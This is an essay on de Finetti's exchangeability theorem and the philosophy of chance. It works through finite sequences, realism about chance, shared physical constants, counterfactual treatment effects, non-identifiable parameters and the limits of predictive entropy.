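A coin will wear out before anyone can observe an endless sequence of tosses, so the sequence is no more observable than the coin's bias. In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz (2025) doubts that there is even a fact about how a coin would land if someone tossed it forever.

A defender of de Finetti can reply that the forecaster needs beliefs only about finite sequences. Schwarz, who defends a modified version of de Finetti's view, sketches a proof of the theorem that starts from a finite number of tosses, N. The proof assumes that the forecaster sets no upper limit on N and that her beliefs about the first few tosses do not depend on N. The share of heads among all N tosses then takes the place of θ, and the approximation improves as N grows.

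Sometimes the finite version gives exactly the same forecasts. Suppose there will be N tosses in total, and every number of heads from 0 to N is equally probable. After s heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (s+1)/(n+2) whatever N is, a result related to what Zabell (1989) calls the finite rule of succession. Seven heads in ten tosses, for example, give a forecast of 2/3. The forecaster's uncertainty about the overall share of heads does depend on N, as it did for the firm with 20 employees, but N makes little difference once it is large. After those ten tosses, the standard deviation of the share is 0.1302 if there are a thousand tosses in total and 0.1307 if the sequence is endless.

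General laws are harder to handle, because no finite run of heads can verify that a coin will always land heads. The philosopher Ian Hacking denied that it makes sense to bet on a general law and cited de Finetti in support. Hintikka replied that de Finetti's results show exactly what such a bet means to a subjectivist.

After ten heads in ten tosses, a forecaster with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives a probability of 9.9% to another hundred heads in a row and 1.1% to another thousand. This probability tends to zero as the run gets longer, so she is certain that the law that the coin always lands heads is false, however many heads she sees. If she had instead started by giving probability 1/2 to the law and spread the other half uniformly over all biases, her figures after the same ten heads would be 92.5% and 91.8%, and they would level off at 11/12 for longer runs. So her bets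 on long finite runs show how much she believes the law.

The unobservable sequence is therefore no problem for the theorem, and a forecaster who measures entropy over a finite target set never needs it. But the sequence does weaken de Finetti's philosophy, because his "observable" events have to include tosses that nobody will ever make. Someone who accepts those tosses may wonder why a coin's bias is so much less acceptable.

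### Chance as a fact about the world

Radium-227 has a half-life of about 42 minutes, so each atom has a 50% chance of decaying within that time. Most people would call this a fact about radium, which was true before anybody had beliefs about it. A realist about chance can accept de Finetti's theorem, because it describes how a rational person's beliefs fit together and doesn't show that chances don't exist. A realist who is unsure of the chance and a sceptic who denies that there is one can make identical forecasts, so no observation will favour either of them.

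Schwarz argues on de Finetti's side by imagining a god who creates a world in which chance is a basic quantity. She turns a dial to set the coin's chance of heads, and then decides separately how each toss will land. Every sequence of results is compatible with every setting between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints. Schwarz asks why an equal number of heads and tails should then make us confident that she set the dial near 1/2.

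Realists usually connect the chance to the results of the tosses by assuming that anyone who knew the chance should adopt it as her degree of belief. If the tosses are also independent given the chance, Bayes' rule follows. De Finetti doesn't need this assumption, because he derives Bayes' rule from the symmetry of the forecaster's beliefs about the results.

The sceptic's position also has a drawback, because someone who follows de Finetti strictly has no beliefs about chance and so can't say that radium has a half-life. Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote that if we dispense with objective chance, "nothing is lost". Schwarz thinks this is an exaggeration if they mean the strict view.

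Skyrms had earlier proposed a milder view, which he called a pragmatic reduction. It treats the distribution π in the theorem as the forecaster's belief about the chance, although no statement about chance translates exactly into statements about results. On this view, a person who calls a coin fair expresses a forecast of 1/2 that no results would change. The forecasts for coin A, which is known to be fair, and coin C, which has a uniform prior, both start at 1/2. After ten heads in a row, the forecast is still 1/2 for coin A but 11/12 for coin C.

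Schwarz develops this by defining a joint distribution for results and chances. For a sequence with s heads in n tosses and any set A of possible chances,

$$P^*(x_{1:n},\,\theta\in A)=\int_A\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

The forecasts determine everything on the right-hand side, so this adds nothing to the forecaster's beliefs about the tosses. But she can now believe that the coin favours heads and that one of the next three tosses will be a tail. She can also believe that radium would have the same half-life even if everybody thought otherwise. The mutual information between θ and future tosses depends only on their joint distribution, so the entropy measure works equally well whether or not chances are real.

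Two scientists whose beliefs have different symmetries could see the same data and conclude, respectively, that the half-life of radium-227 is 42 seconds and 42 years. A strict subjectivist can find the second scientist's beliefs strange, but if they are coherent, she has no standard for calling them wrong. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti demanded rigorous reasoning from all the available information, which would rule out carelessness but perhaps not a careful argument from an odd starting point. Schwarz's solution is to call some priors irrational. This provides a basis for rejecting the second scientist's conclusion, but it gives up much of de Finetti's subjectivism.

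Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007), in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction*, offer another interpretation of formulas that seem to contain unknown probabilities. They break a problem down into "circumstances". For a coin, these might include its shape and the way someone tosses it. An observer could check these circumstances, just as she could check the contents of an urn.

Schwarz also conjectures that chances seem so real because the brain stores beliefs in something like the form of a Beta distribution over a coin's bias. Such a distribution takes only two numbers, which are easy to update, whereas fifty tosses have about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences, far too many for anyone to store a separate probability for each. If he is right, people think in terms of parameters because they could not manage the forecasts without them.

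### Constants that many experiments share

Newton's gravitational constant, G, affects pendulums, falling weights and planets. A forecaster who treats one laboratory's measurements of G as exchangeable can learn their long-run average, but that average is G plus any systematic error in the apparatus.

Suppose she starts with almost no information about G. She thinks each laboratory has its own systematic error, independent of the others, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 units. With endless readings from one laboratory, she would learn all she could about its future readings, but her standard deviation for G would still be 3 units. With endless readings from each of nine laboratories, it would be 1 unit.

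If her target set contains only further readings from the first laboratory, the expected information gain from each new reading falls towards zero, and she may stop while G is still very uncertain. She can avoid this by including in the set readings from laboratories that have not yet measured G. If she regards the laboratories as exchangeable with one another, as well as the readings within each, then G is the limit of the average across laboratories as the number of laboratories grows, so de Finetti's approach can accommodate it.

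But with the wider set of observables, she needs joint forecasts for laboratories that may never exist, and she has to assume that their errors average out to zero. If every laboratory applies the same faulty correction, the limit will include the fault, and adding more laboratories of the same kind will not reveal it. An experiment of a different kind might, but then she also needs forecasts that link the two kinds. A physicist gets such links from one equation containing G. Someone who refused to use G would have to specify them directly, and with ten kinds of experiment there are 45 pairs to consider. This does not refute de Finetti, who allowed parameters as auxiliary devices, but it shows how many separate judgments a parameter can replace.

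### Treatments that nobody gave

A parameter may also describe what would happen if someone acted differently. Suppose a clinic's records show that 70% of the patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 50% of those who did not. The drug may have helped, or the doctors may have given it mainly to patients with milder illness. Even endless records of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations. The forecaster could predict the clinic's future records as well as anyone can and still not know what would happen if the doctors gave the drug to every patient.

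She can add the results of a randomised trial to her observables. The drug's average effect is then a difference between two long-run frequencies, like the difference between two coins' biases. But if nobody runs the trial, her forecasts of its results depend on her assumptions about how the doctors chose which patients got the drug, and she may not be able to test those assumptions with the clinic's records.

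Suppose an endless trial gives recovery rates of 70% with a drug and 50% without it. The share of patients who would recover only with the drug could still be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and the share who would recover only without it anywhere from zero to 30%. No trial can narrow these ranges by itself, because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it at the same time. De Finetti restricted probability to verifiable events, so a forecaster who follows him could not assign a probability to the claim that a particular patient would recover only with the drug. A doctor who worries that the drug harms some of her patients has good reason to reject that restriction. The theorem is unaffected, because it concerns only quantities that someone could observe together.

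### A sum whose parts stay unknown

Some parameters leave no separate trace in the data. Suppose each observation is

$$Y_i=a+b+\varepsilon_i,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster gives a and b independent normal priors, also with mean 0 and variance 1.

The sum a + b starts with variance 2, and after n observations its variance is 2/(1+2n). The difference a − b also starts with variance 2, but it never affects an observation, so its variance stays at 2. Since a is half the sum plus half the difference,

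$$\operatorname{Var}(a\mid y_{1:n})=\frac14\left(\frac{2}{1+2n}+2\right)=\frac12+\frac{1}{2(1+2n)}.$$

| Observations | Standard deviation of a + b | Standard deviation of a | Reducible uncertainty about the next observation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.414 | 1 | 0.792 |
| 10 | 0.309 | 0.724 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.707 | 0.0007 |
| Endless | 0 | 0.707 | 0 |

Ten observations carry 2.20 bits of information about the sum but only 0.47 bits about *a*. With more observations, the information about the sum grows without limit, while the information about *a* never exceeds half a bit.

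The forecaster's uncertainty about a can't even be recovered from her forecasts. Suppose a colleague is certain that b is zero and has a normal prior with variance 2 for a. His prior for a + b is the same as hers, so their forecasts match after every history. Yet after ten observations his standard deviation for a is 0.309 and hers is 0.724. Fortini and Petrone note that the prior in de Finetti's theorem is unique, but it is a prior over F, the distribution from which the observations are drawn. In this model F depends only on a + b, so the theorem determines a distribution for the sum but not for a or b separately.

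Ignoring a and b is an advantage if they don't correspond to anything real. Statisticians often model data such as the galaxy speeds as a mixture of several bell curves. Five different curves can be numbered in 120 ways, all of which give the same forecasts. If the prior treats every numbering alike, no amount of data can reduce the uncertainty about which curve has which number, which stays at $\log_2 120$, or 6.9 bits. The entropy of the parameters would include those bits, while predictive entropy correctly leaves them out.

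Leaving a out is a loss if a matters and another kind of observation could reveal it. Suppose a is the severity of a patient's illness, b is her tendency to exaggerate, and the observations are her scores on a questionnaire. After infinitely many questionnaires, the doctor knows a + b exactly. A blood test that responds only to severity, with noise of variance 1, would lower the standard deviation of a from 0.707 to 0.577 and provide 0.29 bits of information about it, but none about future questionnaire scores. A system with only those scores in its target set would never order the test, even if the treatment depended on severity. The doctor can fix this by adding to the target set results that depend on a alone, such as later blood tests or the outcome of treatment.

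Philosophers disagree about cases in which no possible observation can distinguish a from b. By Vailati's rule, two values of a that lead to the same expectations express the same belief in different words. Suppes gives a similar example from physics, a 1991 proof by Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss that some physical processes fit a deterministic model and a random one equally well, however many observations are made, as long as the measurements have limited accuracy. De Finetti had called the choice between determinism and indeterminism "illusory", and Suppes thinks the result would have pleased him.

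Vailati's rule is harder to accept if a is the amount of pain a patient feels. Even if nothing she says or does could separate her pain from her tendency to exaggerate, most people would still think there is a fact about how much she suffers, and would care about it for its own sake. Neither the theorem nor any choice of target set helps with this case.

### Convergence by the forecaster's own lights

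Convergence "with probability one" is judged by the forecaster's own probability, so it isn't guaranteed when her prior excludes the truth. Suppose she is certain that a coin's bias is at least 0.6, with a uniform prior from 0.6 to 1, and the coin is actually fair. Her forecast approaches 0.6, the closest value to the truth that her prior allows. She keeps losing about 0.03 bits per toss on average compared with forecasting 0.5, even as her own estimate of her reducible uncertainty falls to zero.

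Even a uniform prior over every possible bias excludes patterns in the order of the tosses. Schwarz points out that after a strictly alternating sequence such as HTHTHTHT, a reasonable person expects another H. An exchangeable forecaster can't, because she must treat all sequences with the same numbers of heads and tails alike. After 16 alternating tosses, a forecaster with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 1/2. She attributes 0.961 of the 1 bit of entropy to chance and 0.039 bits to her ignorance of the bias. Someone who had spotted the pattern would have almost no uncertainty about the next toss. If the alternation continues, the exchangeable forecaster will become increasingly confident that the tosses are pure chance.

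A forecaster who works with an explicit parameter and the same prior makes the same mistake, so the mistake does not come from leaving the parameter out. Nor does it contradict the theorem, which describes what follows from a judgement of exchangeability but gives no rule for when to make that judgement. It does limit what de Finetti's philosophy can achieve. Poirier presents the theorem as a solution to David Hume's problem of why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past, but he adds that nothing guarantees good predictions. The theorem explains why a person with exchangeable beliefs learns from frequencies, but it does not show that her predictions will be accurate.

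The entropy measure of reducible uncertainty is the most vulnerable, because people use it to decide when to stop asking questions, and it can approach zero when there is still a pattern to find. Giving other possibilities a small prior probability helps a lot. Suppose the forecaster had initially given 1% probability to strict alternation, with either side equally likely to come first, and 99% to her uniform prior. After the same 16 tosses, she would be 99.9% sure of the alternation. But her beliefs would no longer be exchangeable, and she would have had to think of alternation in advance.

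In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a "universal prior" that would relieve her of that task by allowing for every pattern a computer program can generate. Schwarz notes that this prior has very few of the symmetries that de Finetti's approach needs, and that no computer can calculate it exactly.
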